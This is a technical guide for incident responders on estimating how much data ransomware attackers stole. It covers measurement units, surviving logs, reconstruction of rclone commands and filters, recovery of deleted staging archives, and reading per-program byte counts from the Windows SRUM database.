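# Estimating how much data was stolen in double-extortion ransomware attacks

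## What investigators have to measure and what survives when logs are wiped

Double extortion is a form of ransomware in which criminals copy a victim's data out of the network, a step called exfiltration, before they encrypt it. They then demand payment both for the key that unlocks the files and for not publishing the stolen copy. Good backups remove the need for the key but don't prevent publication. Ransomware groups name victims and publish stolen data on websites called leak sites. These sites first appeared in late 2019, according to WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET.

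Victims can usually see what attackers encrypted, but it is much harder to establish what they copied, because copying leaves the original in place and attackers commonly delete the logs. Sometimes investigators cannot tell whether any data was taken. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports confirmed or suspected theft in about 77% of the ransomware intrusions that Google's Mandiant consultants handled in 2025, up from 57% the year before. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a review of 661 incidents of all kinds, found confirmed theft in 49.77% of ransomware cases and confirmed or possible theft in 53.92%. Different clients and a different threshold for "suspected" probably explain much of the gap between the two firms. Sophos attributes its uncertain cases mainly to missing firewall logs.

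### The attack in order

The FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2026) advisory on Gunra, a group that rents its ransomware to other criminals, describes attackers first getting in through known flaws in firewalls and in VPN gateways, the devices through which staff connect from outside. The attackers then steal administrator passwords and move from machine to machine until they reach the servers that hold the files.

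Next the attackers look for damaging material. In one intrusion that Sadayappan and colleagues describe, the attackers searched for "passport", "i9" (the US employment eligibility form) and "cyber insurance", the last perhaps to find out how large a ransom the victim's policy would cover.

Many attackers then collect the chosen files in a compressed file, called a staging archive, and upload it. Gunra attackers uploaded archives from at least one victim to the file-sharing service Mega, and the FBI puts the volume at up to tens of terabytes. Other attackers skip the archive and copy the folders directly with a transfer tool. A popular one is rclone, a free command-line program that copies files to cloud storage or remote servers. It appeared in about 28% of the Mandiant cases with confirmed or suspected theft.

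Attackers generally remove traces of their activity after copying the data, but the timing varies. Gunra's operators delete system and network access logs and clear the command history while they are still at work. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency updated in August 2026, describes Medusa attackers giving rclone and its configuration file inconspicuous names (lsp.exe and ngconf.txt, in one example) and removing their tools after encryption.

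Encryption is the last large step of an attack, and the one the victim notices. Before encrypting, attackers often delete the snapshots that Windows keeps of its disks, which blocks recovery and also removes older copies of the evidence. But the Windows event logs may survive encryption unless somebody deletes them on purpose. Gunra's ransomware, for example, skips the system folder that holds them so that the machine still runs and the victim can read the ransom note.

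In the Sophos cases, the copying came about 79 hours after the attack began and only 1.87 hours before anyone detected it. This timing makes the theft hard to prevent but helps investigators measure it, because the traces are still fresh at detection. Those traces may be gone a week later.

### Five meanings of "how much"

A figure such as "300 gigabytes stolen" can refer to different things. Source bytes are the size of the stolen files on the victim's disks. Wire bytes are the size of what crossed the network, after any compression and including protocol overhead (the addressing and control data in every packet). Published bytes are the size of the data the attackers later released. The size of a theft can also mean the number of files stolen or the number of people those files concern.

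Suppose attackers take a folder that Windows displays as 100 GB. Windows counts in binary gigabytes of 1,073,741,824 bytes, so the folder holds 107.4 billion bytes, or 107.4 GB in decimal gigabytes of one billion bytes. The attackers compress it to 60% of its size, or 64.4 billion bytes, and 3% overhead brings the network traffic to 66.4 billion. Without compression, the traffic would have been 110.6 billion bytes, more than the folder itself holds. The attackers later publish two of the archive's five equal parts, which total 25.8 billion bytes. A newspaper might therefore report the same theft as 100, 107, 66 or 26 GB, and each figure would be an accurate measurement of something different.

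Confusing decimal and binary units causes an error of about 7% for gigabytes and 10% for terabytes, which is easily avoided by recording sizes in bytes. Compression causes a larger error. Text and databases shrink a great deal while photographs and video hardly shrink at all, so 66 GB of network traffic could be 64 GB of photographs or a couple of hundred gigabytes of database exports. To estimate the original size of the files from the traffic, an investigator needs to know what kind of files were sent and whether the attackers compressed them.

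The amount of data a group publishes is an even weaker measure of how much it stole. The group may release everything, some of it, or nothing because the victim paid or a buyer came forward. The British Library's attackers put hundreds of gigabytes online in 2023, while Gunra's previews typically list file names without the contents.

No one can derive the two counts from the number of bytes, either. A two-megabyte payroll spreadsheet can list every employee at a company, while a terabyte of engineering drawings may contain no one's name.

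### Why intact logs would not settle it

Deleted logs usually did not contain a record of which files were stolen. Windows can record each opening of a file, but Microsoft's *Audit File System* explains that it does so only for files and folders with a matching audit list, and the lists that come with the system generate no events. In the table of defaults in Microsoft's *Audit policy recommendations*, auditing of sign-ins is on, but the entries for file systems and file shares are blank. On an ordinary server with every log intact, an investigator can therefore see that an administrator account signed in at one in the morning but find no event for any of the files it then opened.

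Servers usually don't log access to individual files because there would be too many entries to process and store. IBM, whose X-Force team investigates such incidents, points out that a connection between two machines creates a handful of log entries, while copying tens of thousands of files could create tens of thousands. Companies can turn on file auditing, and IBM advises those that do to keep at least 90 days of logs. Its investigators rarely find auditing turned on in organisations that have not already had a large theft, mainly, they think, because few people realise that the record is missing. Even when these logs exist, an entry showing that a file was opened is not evidence that it was copied out of the network, because backup software and virus scanners open files too.

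In IBM's experience, investigators can often reconstruct how the attackers got in, where they went and even how much data they sent, but not which files they took. The fallback is to assume that the attackers took everything they could reach. This is safe but expensive, because the victim then has to review the data and notify people as if all of it had been stolen.

### Who needs the figure, and how soon

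Regulators' deadlines come first. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach of personal data and, where possible, give the approximate number of people and records involved. The US health privacy rules under HIPAA allow at most 60 days from discovery to tell patients. Neither rule requires a figure in bytes, so an estimate of volume is useful here only for helping to establish which files were taken, and the list of files only for helping to identify the people in them. Those people need to know which of their details were copied, such as a passport scan or just a work telephone number.

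Waiting for the attackers to publish the stolen data does not help investigators meet the first of those deadlines. In the Sophos data, 49.07% of the ransomware cases with confirmed theft ended in a public leak within 19.5 days, so more than half the victims still had no leaked data to check an estimate against at that point.

The decision on paying comes just as early. Medusa's note demands contact within 48 hours, and Gunra's within five to seven days. Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*, treat this as a game in which the attacker knows whether data left and the victim does not. Let V be the cost of recovering without the key, T the damage if the data leaks, L the legal and moral cost of paying, and μ the victim's estimate of the probability that data really left. From their payoffs it follows that paying makes sense for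 the victim only when the ransom is below

μT + V − L.

With decent backups V is small, so the most a victim would pay depends mainly on μ and T. If T is $2 million, V is $200,000 and L is $100,000, a victim certain that data was stolen would pay up to $2.1 million, and one certain that it was not would pay up to $100,000. An attacker who took nothing therefore has good reason to pretend otherwise by sending a file listing or a few sample documents. Meurs and colleagues report that in an earlier model, calibrated on real cases, the most likely outcome was that attackers send such "proof" whether or not they hold the data. They also cite an analysis of 429 attacks known to the Dutch police and an incident response company, in which ransoms were about 5.5 times as large when data was stolen, although victims did not pay significantly more often.

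The formula overstates the benefit of paying because it assumes that payment keeps the stolen data private. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) notes that the 2024 police operation against the LockBit group found data the group had promised to delete. If payment removes only part of T, the most a sensible victim would pay is lower. Payment in theft-only cases has fallen, reaching a historic low of 15% in the second quarter of 2026 among clients of Coveware, a firm that handles extortion cases. Victims who also lose their files have another reason to pay, and in Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of those with encrypted data did so.

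### Which records survive

An attacker with administrator rights on a server can delete anything stored on it. Whether a record survives therefore depends first on where it is kept, then on whether the attacker knew about it and bothered to delete it.

| Record | What it counts or contains | Where it is kept | Can an administrator on the server erase it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-access events, if switched on | Each opening of an audited file | Windows event log on the server | Yes, except for copies already forwarded elsewhere |
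| Transfer tool's settings and logs | Folders and file types chosen, destination, sometimes file names | Server's disk | Yes, though deleted files may be partly recoverable |
| Staging archives | Compressed size and the list of files inside | Server's disk | Yes, with the same chance of recovery |
| SRUM (System Resource Usage Monitor), a Windows database of network use | Bytes sent and received by each program | Windows system folder on the server | Yes |
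| Memory, page file and hibernation file | Fragments of file names, commands and contents | Server's memory and disk | Yes; a reboot or ordinary use also destroys them |
| Central log store | Copies of whatever events the server forwarded | A separate machine | Not without access to that machine |
| Firewall or flow records | Wire bytes for each connection | Firewall or a separate collector | Not without access to the firewall or collector |
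| Internet provider's totals | Wire bytes for the whole line | Provider | No |
| SharePoint and OneDrive logs | Views, copies and downloads of each file | Microsoft's cloud | Not through rights on the server alone |
| Attackers' storage and leak site | Files held or published | Attackers' own accounts | Outside the victim's control; the attackers can delete them |

Several of these rows are egress records, meaning records of outbound traffic kept by a firewall, flow collector or internet provider. They are usually the safest evidence in the table, but the condition "not without access" in the last column matters. Flaws in firewalls and VPN gateways are among the most common ways in, and an attacker who entered by taking over the firewall may well hold administrator rights on the device that counted the traffic. Sadayappan and colleagues list firewall traffic records among the evidence that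 attackers deleted.

Logs can also expire before investigators collect them. Sophos found that cases with logs lost to short retention had doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep only seven days of logs by default, and some only 24 hours. If attackers finished copying data two hours before detection, a 24-hour log still covers the end of the copying at detection, but none of it two days later. Memory is even more fragile, and a week's delay in copying a disk, or one restart, may lose what IBM regards as the best remaining chance of recovering file names. Recovering them is also slow. IBM mentions a ransomware case in which the attackers uploaded directly from nearly two dozen machines to several cloud accounts, far more machines than a team can comfortably analyze by hand.

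An estimate has to combine two kinds of records, because no single row in the table supplies everything. The records that are hardest for attackers to reach contain byte counts but no file names, and those with file names are mostly stored on the server, where attackers can delete them.

### A firm with two servers

A hypothetical firm, used here as a worked example, has two file servers, A and B, behind one firewall. Attackers gained administrator rights on both, cleared the Windows event logs, encrypted the shared folders and left a note in which they claimed to have the firm's data. The firm had never switched on file-access auditing. Its managers don't know whether data left A, B, both or neither, but they must report to the regulator within 72 hours.

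## Working out which files the transfer tool was told to take

When no log of file access exists, the instructions that the attackers gave their transfer tool are often the best guide to which files were stolen. The instructions specify a source folder and a destination, and many attackers add rules to exclude files they don't want. An investigator who recovers these settings can apply them to a backup to see which files match. The investigator first needs to know when the tool was on each machine and when it ran, because the files on a server change from day to day.

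### Dating the copy

The theft window is the period when data could have left, based on the evidence. On each machine, it starts when the transfer tool first appears and ends at the last sign that the tool was running. If no such sign survives, the investigator has to use a later event, such as when the tool was deleted or the machine was disconnected.

Windows keeps several traces that can help date a transfer program's installation and use. *Legitimate exfiltration tools* (Ndong, 2023), a laboratory study for the French security company Synacktiv, takes the installation time from the creation date of the program's folder. Rclone and other programs that need no installation can leave an entry in UserAssist, a part of the Windows registry that records a program's location, number of runs and last run time. Magnet Forensics' *Investigating data exfiltration* adds Shimcache, a compatibility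 cache whose entries can outlast the program they describe. None of these traces gives the length of every run, and UserAssist leaves all runs before the last undated.

A wrong end time can make the estimated transfer window many times too long. The DFIR Report's *Hide Your RDP* (2025) reconstructs a 2024 intrusion that ended in RansomHub ransomware. On the third day, the attackers ran rclone on several file servers, and the transfer took 40 minutes. They deleted rclone's files about 20 hours later. An investigator who had only the deletion time to mark the end of the transfer would have estimated a window of more than 20 hours. At 1 gigabit per second, a line can upload at most 300 GB in 40 minutes, but 9 TB in 20 hours.

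The time of encryption is an even worse substitute. *Detecting Rclone* (Greetham, 2021) reports that in every case the security company NCC Group had seen by then, copying happened long before encryption, often days before, and that rclone frequently ran for several hours. In the newer Sophos cases, the gap between copying and detection was about two hours. Because the timing varies so much, the window for each machine has to be set from that machine's own traces.

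### What rclone leaves behind

Rclone normally stores the destination for the files in a configuration file, which is called rclone.conf according to *Usage*, part of the program's manual. On Windows the file is usually in the user's application data folder, but if there is a copy in rclone's own program folder, rclone uses that instead. Each destination has a section with the type of storage and the login details. The file that Greetham's colleagues recovered in one case had three entries: Mega as the storage service, an Outlook address as the user name, and a password. Rclone obscures such passwords, but according to its documentation the program can reverse this. It stores access tokens, the long strings that some services use in place of a password, in plain text. Investigators may be able to use these credentials to find the stolen files.

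The configuration file can also help show when the data was copied. If a service uses tokens, rclone has to update them in the file, so rclone was possibly running when the file was last changed. Each save also deletes the previous version of the file, which forensic software can sometimes recover.

Rclone's configuration file normally doesn't record the source folder or which files were chosen. Cautious attackers can also do without the file, since rclone can hold its settings in memory or take the destination and login from the command line. They can also encrypt it so that nobody can read it without the password.

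The command that started the copy shows which files the attackers chose. Greetham gives a typical example, `rclone copy E: remote:data`, which copies all of drive E to a folder called "data" in the attackers' account. Ndong points out that Windows does not log such commands by default. They may still survive in security software logs, in a script the attackers left behind, in memory, or in the separate event log for PowerShell, the Windows scripting program.

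Even a complete command may depend on other files. The RansomHub attackers used a small Visual Basic script to start a batch file, which started rclone. Rclone then read the permitted file types from a text file called include.txt, so anyone who recovered only the batch file would have known the folder but not the file types. Huntress' *Data Exfiltration and Threat Actor Infrastructure Exposed* describes attackers who ran a backup program under the name winupdate.exe and pointed it to a file, new.txt, that presumably listed what to take. The analysts found the command in the PowerShell log, but the machine went offline before they could retrieve new.txt, so the selection remained unknown. Rclone can also read any of its options from environment variables, which do not appear in the command.

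Investigators can't find these commands just by searching for "rclone.exe", because attackers often rename the program. Greetham found it disguised as svchost.exe, a standard Windows process. Elastic's *Potential Data Exfiltration via Rclone*, a guide for security analysts, mentions another disguise, TrendFileSecurityCheck.exe, a name that suggests an antivirus product. The guide recommends comparing a program's current name with the original file name embedded in it, which renaming does not change.

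The best find would be a log written by rclone itself. Rclone writes a log file only if the user asks for one, and its default messages are mostly errors and warnings. If the "verbose" option is also on, the log names each file transferred, and one log format adds the size. Attackers have little reason to turn on this logging except to diagnose a failing upload. The Rclone documentation also describes optional reports that list the files in a copy. Rclone writes these entries while it works, and the documentation calls them a prediction of what should happen to each file, so a report is good evidence of what the attackers selected but weaker evidence that a given file arrived.

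### The options that narrow a copy

By default, rclone copies everything beneath the source folder. Rclone's *Filtering, includes and excludes* describes the options that narrow the selection, most of which can mislead an investigator who later tries to repeat it.

| Option | Effect on the copy | What can go wrong when repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| `--include`, `--exclude` | Selects or skips files by folder, name or type | Capital and small letters count as different by default |
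| `--filter` | Mixes both kinds of rule in one list | The first rule that matches a file decides, so the order matters |
| `--files-from` | Copies only the files in a given list | Useless without the list; rclone then ignores the name filters above |
| `--max-age`, `--min-age` | Selects files by the time of their last change | Relative ages count back from the moment of the run; "M" means months and "m" minutes |
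| `--max-size`, `--min-size` | Selects files by size | A number without a unit means binary kilobytes of 1,024 bytes |
| `--max-depth` | Limits how many levels of subfolders rclone enters | The count starts at the source folder, not at the top of the drive |
| `--max-transfer`, `--max-duration` | Stops the run at a given volume or time | Does not narrow the selection, so the total will exceed what left |

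Cisco Talos' *Talos IR ransomware engagements and the significance of timeliness in incident response* reproduces a command from a real attack that uses several of these. The attackers had renamed rclone to wininit.exe and pointed it at a shared folder. They limited it to files changed within the past year and excluded 20 file extensions, among them those of Outlook mailboxes, databases, technical drawings, disk images and programs. The RansomHub attackers' command would select very different files from the same server. It listed 14 file types to include, such as Word, Excel and PDF documents, photographs, and the Outlook mailboxes that the first command excluded.

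Small details in the Talos command also affect the total. Its exclusion list has MOV, a video format, in capitals, so rclone would have skipped CLIP.MOV but copied clip.mov. The list also has no dot before the file endings, so excluding "log" also excludes a file named "catalog". An ordinary Windows search used to exclude the same file types would wrongly leave out clip.mov and count catalog.

If an investigator reuses the one-year limit two months after the theft, rclone counts back from the new date and leaves out the oldest two months of files that the attackers had selected. The investigator can avoid this by giving rclone a fixed date instead. Because the source was a network share, the traces of the tool may have been on one machine and the files on another. In that case, the investigator needs the backup of the server holding the share.

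### What five transfer tools record by default

Rclone is popular with attackers, but some of the other tools they use keep much better records. Ndong used five free programs, with their default settings, to send documents from a Windows test machine to a server or a cloud account, and monitored which files and registry entries changed. The machine had only the default Windows logging, because that is what Synacktiv usually finds at its clients.

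| Tool and version | Names of copied files | Sizes | What else remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodSync 12.3.4.4 | Yes | Yes, for each file | Time of each copy, source path, destination, account |
| FreeFileSync 12.5 | Yes | Total for the session | Time of each copy, source folder, destination, account |
| WinSCP 6.1.1 | No | No | Last local folders used, past destinations |
| Megatools 1.11.1 | No | No | Location of the program, time of last run, a cache file |
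| rclone 1.63.1 | No | No | Location of the program, time of last run, configuration file |

GoodSync, a backup and synchronisation program, keeps a nearly ideal record. It starts a new log for each session and writes a line for every file, so an investigator can add up the file sizes to get the total source bytes.

FreeFileSync writes a report for each session that lists each file by name but gives only their total size, which was 9.64 MB for six items in one of Ndong's tests. The "creating file" line appears before the upload has succeeded, so someone who extracts only those lines can count files as stolen that were never uploaded. In another test, the server refused the file immediately after that line, and the error appears in the same report.

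WinSCP, a graphical program for sending files to servers, can log file names and sizes, but only if the user turns logging on, which Ndong thinks attackers are unlikely to do. Even without logging, the registry holds the last local folders and the remote destinations, but not the times of individual transfers. WinSCP's portable version, which needs no installation, stores the same information in a configuration file in a temporary folder instead of in the registry.

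Ndong found no list of files left behind by Megatools, a set of command-line programs for Mega, or by rclone, even when rclone was run through its graphical interface. A company can find out what attackers selected with these two tools only if it was already logging command lines at the time of the attack.

The results apply to 2023 versions of the tools and to attackers who leave the settings and logs alone. An attacker can delete a GoodSync log as easily as any other file. The results may also understate what can be recovered, because Ndong did not search deleted disk space or memory, where file names can turn up even after a copy with rclone.

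### Building the candidate set

The candidate set is all the files that the attackers' tool, with its known settings, would have copied if it had finished. Investigators work it out on a backup rather than the attacked server, because ransomware usually adds its own extension to file names, and a filter for PDF files would then find none. Encryption also changes the file dates that an age limit depends on.

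The procedure for rclone is as follows.

1. Restore the last backup from before the theft window to a separate machine, keeping the folder structure and the modification dates.
2. Run rclone on the restored copy with the attackers' source folder and every recovered filter, replacing relative ages with fixed dates. The Rclone documentation describes a command, `rclone size`, that counts the matching files and adds up their sizes without copying anything.
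3. List the same files by name with `rclone lsl`, which prints the size, date and path of each.
4. Repeat this for every run and every machine, then merge the lists so that a file selected twice counts once. Rclone itself skips files that are already identical at the destination, so repeating a command does not normally send everything again.
5. Record the total in bytes.

The backup never quite matches the server at the time of the theft. It lacks files that staff created since the backup and still has some that they deleted. With a backup from the night before, the difference is one day's work, but with a monthly backup it could be significant, particularly if the attackers set the tool to take only recent files.

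Investigators often have only some of the settings. If they know the source folder but not the filters, they have to count the whole folder. If they have only the configuration file, they know the destination but not which files were selected, so they have to assume that the attackers took everything their account could read.

The candidate set is too large if the copy was interrupted or skipped files. The connection may have failed, the attackers may have stopped early, or rclone may have reached a limit on volume or time. Rclone may also have been unable to read some files because another program had locked them. If the candidate set is 100 GB and other evidence indicates that only 40 GB left the network, the volume estimate falls to 40 GB, but the victim still has to treat every file in the set as possibly stolen. Rclone copies four files at a time by default, and without a log nobody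 can tell which ones it had reached.

The reconstructed set of files will be too small if the attackers used a second tool or if investigators missed a run of the first. Ndong's team increasingly finds several administration tools on the same machine, any of which might have sent data. In the RansomHub case, the attackers also opened documents on the file shares in web browsers and WordPad two days before they ran rclone, and reconstructing the rclone command would not show what they read. So it makes sense to look for other transfer programs even after finding a complete rclone command. NVISO's *MEGAsync Forensics and Intrusion Attribution* (2024) describes such a check. MEGAsync, Mega's own desktop program, keeps a cache that lists the files in the account. In NVISO's investigation, both the cache and the logs indicated that the attackers had not yet sent any of the client's data through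 MEGAsync.

Both errors can occur in the same attack, so the candidate set is neither a maximum nor a minimum. It is probably most reliable when investigators have the full command from every machine where they found the tool, and least reliable when they have one script from one server and assume the others were similar.

At the firm with servers A and B, the investigators recover the attackers' rclone settings and apply them to backups of both servers. The settings select 520 GB of files, which rclone would display as about 484 GiB. This is the size of the files on the servers, and the attackers have all of them only if every copy finished. The firm can already tell the regulator which folders are at risk, but it doesn't yet know whether the attackers took all 520 GB, a small part of it, or more using some other tool.

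### Recovering deleted staging archives

When attackers pack files into a staging archive before uploading them, the archive's index lists exactly which files they chose. They usually delete the archive afterwards, but Windows only marks its space as free, and the contents remain until something overwrites them. Forensic software can search this free space for the byte patterns that archives begin with, a technique called carving.

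An investigator may still be able to read the list of files in a password-protected archive. ManageEngine's *Data staging for exfiltration* explains that 7-Zip encrypts file names only if the user adds a separate option. Without that option, an investigator can read the names and sizes but not open the files. An incomplete zip file may also contain some names, because the format repeats each file's name just before its contents. The 7z format keeps its index at the end, so a fragment without the end has no names.

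If the archive is gone, its file list may survive elsewhere on the disk. IBM's *Disk forensics to uncover exfiltrated file details* describes a simulated theft in which an attacker copied 5,000 files from a company share, compressed them and deleted them. The investigators searched the free space and found the remains of a progress report from the copying, which included file names. They searched the whole disk for those names and found matches in the Master File Table, where Windows records each file's name, dates and location. Entries for deleted files stay there until Windows reuses them. About 2,000 of the 5,000 names were still recoverable with their dates, but often without the full path, because the folders were gone too.

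The table also holds the complete contents of very small files. In IBM's test, one of these was the output from 7-Zip, which listed the names, locations and sizes of the files it packed. Two Windows journals that record changes to files can fill some gaps, but they may go back only a few days on a busy machine, and staging and uploading data make a machine busy.

IBM's *Memory forensics to uncover exfiltrated file details* continues the same test and reports finding more in the server's memory than on its disk. A simple text search of the memory produced over 80,000 matches for the names of the 5,000 files, but many were repeats, so the number does not show how many different files the search found. Some matches included the full path, which the disk search had not provided. The investigators also recovered the command that created the archive, including its password. If carving recovers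 the archive itself, the password opens it, and IBM considers opening the archive the most accurate way to establish what an attacker staged. The RansomHub case provides some support from a real attack, because analysts found traces of rclone's configuration file in file-system data extracted from memory, although the monitoring software had no record of the file being created.

A file in a staging archive may not have left the network, since the upload may have failed. Even so, a recovered list is usually more precise than a candidate set, and investigators can use it to check one. If the archive contains files from a folder that the known rclone settings would not have covered, the attacker ran rclone another time or used another tool.

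Delay and restarts destroy much of this evidence, and IBM notes that people often shut down their computer immediately when they see something suspicious. Deleted data is lost even sooner on solid-state drives, because they routinely clear freed space in the background. A victim hurrying to resume work can destroy the most evidence by restoring a backup onto the attacked disks. It is safer to copy the memory first, then the disks, and to restore the files to different hardware.

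## Reading per-program byte counts from the Windows SRUM database

A recovered rclone command shows which files the attackers selected, but not how many of them rclone sent before it stopped. On some Windows machines, the System Resource Usage Monitor (SRUM) can help because it records about once an hour how many bytes each program has sent and received.

Microsoft designed SRUM to track how programs use the processor, the network and the battery. It has been part of Windows since Windows 8, is on by default, and supplies the data for the "App history" tab in Task Manager. Investigators took little notice of it until Yogesh Khatri of Champlain College published a paper on it in 2015, according to *Evidence of Execution* (2026), a guide on a digital forensics blog.

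The database is a single file, `C:\Windows\System32\sru\SRUDB.dat`. Ransomware that does not encrypt the Windows system folder, such as Gunra's, leaves the database readable. Attackers can delete it, but Afonin (2025) notes in *Analyzing the Windows SRUM Database* that few people know about the file and users rarely clear it. Task Manager has a button for deleting the usage history, but in tests reported in *Evidence of Execution*, pressing it did not immediately remove the rows from the database.

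### Windows Server has no network counts

SRUM helps least on file servers. Microsoft's *Guidance for Incident Responders* says that among server editions of Windows, only Server 2019 and later have SRUM, and that even there Windows does not record the network data. Other investigators' experience fits this. Fischer (2019), in *Beyond Windows Forensics with Built-in Microsoft Tooling*, listed locating SRUM on servers as an open problem, and the practitioner's note *SRUM (System Resource Usage Monitor)* reports finding no database on Server 2016. Checking the table on a server is still worthwhile because it takes only minutes and Microsoft does not discuss each server version separately.

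SRUM is therefore most useful when the attackers ran their transfer tool on desktop Windows. This can include thefts from a server. If the attackers connected one of the server's shared folders to a workstation and uploaded from there, the byte count is on the workstation. In a February 2026 INC ransomware case, Huntress found that the attackers had connected a share to the machine as drive F.

On Server 2019 and later, a different SRUM table may offer a rough substitute. It records how many bytes each program that ran read from disk. A program must read a file to upload it, so the bytes that rclone read should roughly match the source bytes. The figure will be too high if rclone read some files twice, for instance to calculate a checksum. *Evidence of Execution* describes these columns as promising but too little tested to rely on, and the meaning of some values in this table is undocumented,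 according to a comment in the code of Plaso, an open-source timeline tool. The figure could probably distinguish a theft of 5 GB from one of 500 GB, but not 300 GB from 320 GB.

### What one row contains

The network counts are in a table with the unwieldy name `{973F5D5C-1D90-4944-BE8E-24B94231A174}`. Its main fields are these:

| Field | What it holds | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| TimeStamp | The time when Windows wrote the row | The traffic is older: it took place between the previous write and this one |
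| AppId | A number for the program | A second table, SruDbIdMapTable, gives the program's full path |
| UserId | A number for the account that ran the program | The same table gives the account's security identifier, which remains even if the attackers delete the account |
| InterfaceLuid | The network connection, including a code for its type | 6 is Ethernet, 71 wireless, 131 a tunnel, and 24 loopback, meaning traffic that stays inside the machine |
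| L2ProfileId | A number for the network, mainly useful for Wi-Fi | The Windows registry gives the network's name |
| BytesSent | Bytes the program sent since the previous write | The figure to add up |
| BytesRecvd | Bytes the program received since the previous write | A high value may mean that files came in from another machine |

The table has no field for the destination. Afonin writes that SRUM records outgoing addresses and port numbers, but neither appears in the field list in *Parse SRUM Network Usage*, by the forensic software company Binalyze, or in the description in *Evidence of Execution*. A row can show that rclone sent 60 GB in an hour, but not whether the data went to Mega or to a local backup device.

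Sources also disagree about whether the table identifies the program, but it probably does. Baggett (2025), in *SRUM-DUMP Version 3*, uses the example of an imaginary theft by malware.exe and says that the network rows do not list the program directly, so the investigator has to match them by time with a list of programs that were running. If that were generally true, SRUM could give a total only for everything running in the same hour, not for rclone alone. But OpenText's *SRUM Database Parser* describes an AppId column in every SRUM record, and *Evidence of Execution*, which uses an edition of Baggett's tool, shows a program path beside each byte count. Baggett's remark is probably a slip or specific to his example.

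### From the locked file to a total

1. Copy the database, the other files in its folder, and the SOFTWARE part of the registry, which the parser needs for network names. With a disk image this is ordinary copying. A running Windows system locks the database, so the investigator needs a tool that gets around the lock. Baggett's free program SRUM-DUMP extracts the file through the disk snapshots that Windows keeps. Velociraptor, an open-source tool for collecting evidence from many machines at once, reads it directly from the raw disk, as Cohen, in *Digging into the System Resource Usage Monitor (SRUM)*, describes.
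2. Check whether Windows closed the database properly. In ransomware cases it often did not, because the machine crashed or somebody pulled the plug. The command `esentutl /mh SRUDB.dat` shows the state, and `esentutl /p SRUDB.dat` repairs a damaged file. *Evidence of Execution* advises doing the repair on a machine with the same version and build of Windows. It is sensible to work on a second copy and to try the program's recovery mode first. That mode replays the database's log files, whereas a repair may discard damaged parts.
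3. Convert the database into a spreadsheet or something similar. SRUM-DUMP does this, and so does SrumECmd, the choice of Packt's *SRUM*, part of a book on responding to ransomware. OpenText's parser reads only the main file and ignores the logs, so with that tool the recovery in step 2 matters more.
4. Find the program that sent the data. Sort the rows by bytes sent and look at every large sender, not only at rclone.exe.
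5. Add up BytesSent for that program. One program can have several rows for the same hour, and all of them count. The summary query in Velociraptor's *Windows.Forensics.SRUM* groups the rows by program, user and network connection, then gives the total sent along with the earliest and latest row.
6. Compare the rows with the theft window. A row written at 02:05 covers traffic since about 01:05, so the row before the window opens does not belong to the theft, but the one just after it closes may. SRUM times are in UTC, while other records may use local time.

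Step 4 needs the most judgement. If the attackers renamed rclone, the full path is usually enough to identify it. The real svchost.exe runs from System32, so an svchost.exe in a user's download folder that sends 50 GB overnight is almost certainly something else. Magnet Forensics' *SRUM* suggests filtering out all the normal program folders and examining what remains. In its example, this reveals the WannaCry ransomware in a folder with a meaningless name under ProgramData. Sorting by volume also helps find tools other than rclone. Huntress has seen attackers steal data with the backup programs restic and BackBlaze, the cloud-storage tool s5cmd, and finger.exe, an old utility that comes with Windows.

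If only the attackers used the program, every row for it belongs to the theft, and any rows outside the window mean that the window is too narrow. If staff also used it, as with a web browser or the company's own backup software, the investigator has to subtract their normal traffic. SRUM usually contains several earlier weeks of the program's traffic for comparison.

### What the byte count includes

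Investigators have used SRUM for more than ten years, but no published test appears to compare an SRUM total with a transfer of known size. They therefore have to judge its accuracy from descriptions, some of which conflict.

*Evidence of Execution* states that the counts include protocol overhead and retransmitted data, and that they reflect the compressed size if the program compressed the files. BytesSent would therefore measure the bytes sent over the network. On a poor connection, retries could add more than protocol overhead does, because a file whose upload fails near the end and starts again is counted almost twice.

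It is less clear whether SRUM counts local traffic together with internet traffic. Afonin says that it does not record local connections, but he cites no test. *Evidence of Execution* assumes the opposite in its example of an employee copying company files to a laptop, where the copy would appear as bytes received by Explorer, the Windows file manager. The possible connection types also include loopback, but this is only weak evidence that SRUM counts local traffic, because the codes come from a general Windows list and SRUM may not use them all.

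SoftPerfect's *Some network activity is not monitored*, a help page for a different traffic monitor, explains that Windows file-sharing traffic comes from the SYSTEM process and cannot be attributed to a particular program. If SRUM has the same limitation, it would record files copied from one server to another under System instead of Explorer.

Until someone tests this, it is safer to assume that BytesSent may include local traffic. This would rarely matter when rclone's settings point to a cloud service, but it would matter a great deal if the attackers first gathered files from several servers on one machine. Adding up the bytes sent by each machine would then count the same files twice, once when they were copied to that machine and again when they left the network.

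The internet line's upload speed gives a quick check on how much of the recorded traffic could have left the network. A line with an upload speed of 100 megabits per second can carry at most 45 GB an hour. If a one-hour row on such a line shows 60 GB sent, some of that traffic must have been local. A firewall total for the same hours is a better check where one exists.

An investigator can also run the missing test on a spare machine with the same Windows build. The investigator would use rclone to send a file of exactly 10 billion bytes to a cloud account, wait for the next SRUM row, then send the same file to another computer on the local network and wait again. A first row of about 10.3 billion bytes would mean the count includes overhead, and a second row of similar size would mean it includes local traffic. The two transfers must be in different hours, or SRUM may combine them. The test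 takes an afternoon, which seems well worth it for a case that may end up in court.

### How faults show up in the rows

| What happened | What the rows look like | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| The machine went down before the last write | The program's rows end abruptly, while other traces show it running later | Too low, usually by up to an hour of traffic |
| The machine was asleep or switched off for a time | More than about 70 minutes between two writes | None, but the traffic is harder to date |
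| The database is damaged | The parser reports an error or recovers only some of the rows | Too low until repaired, and perhaps afterwards |
| The attackers deleted the database | No file, or no rows older than the attack | Unknown |
| The attackers put their code inside a normal program | A familiar program sends far more than in earlier weeks | Correct for the machine, but under the wrong name |
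| One machine passed files to another | One machine's received bytes resemble another's sent bytes in the same hours | Too high if both machines' sent bytes are added |

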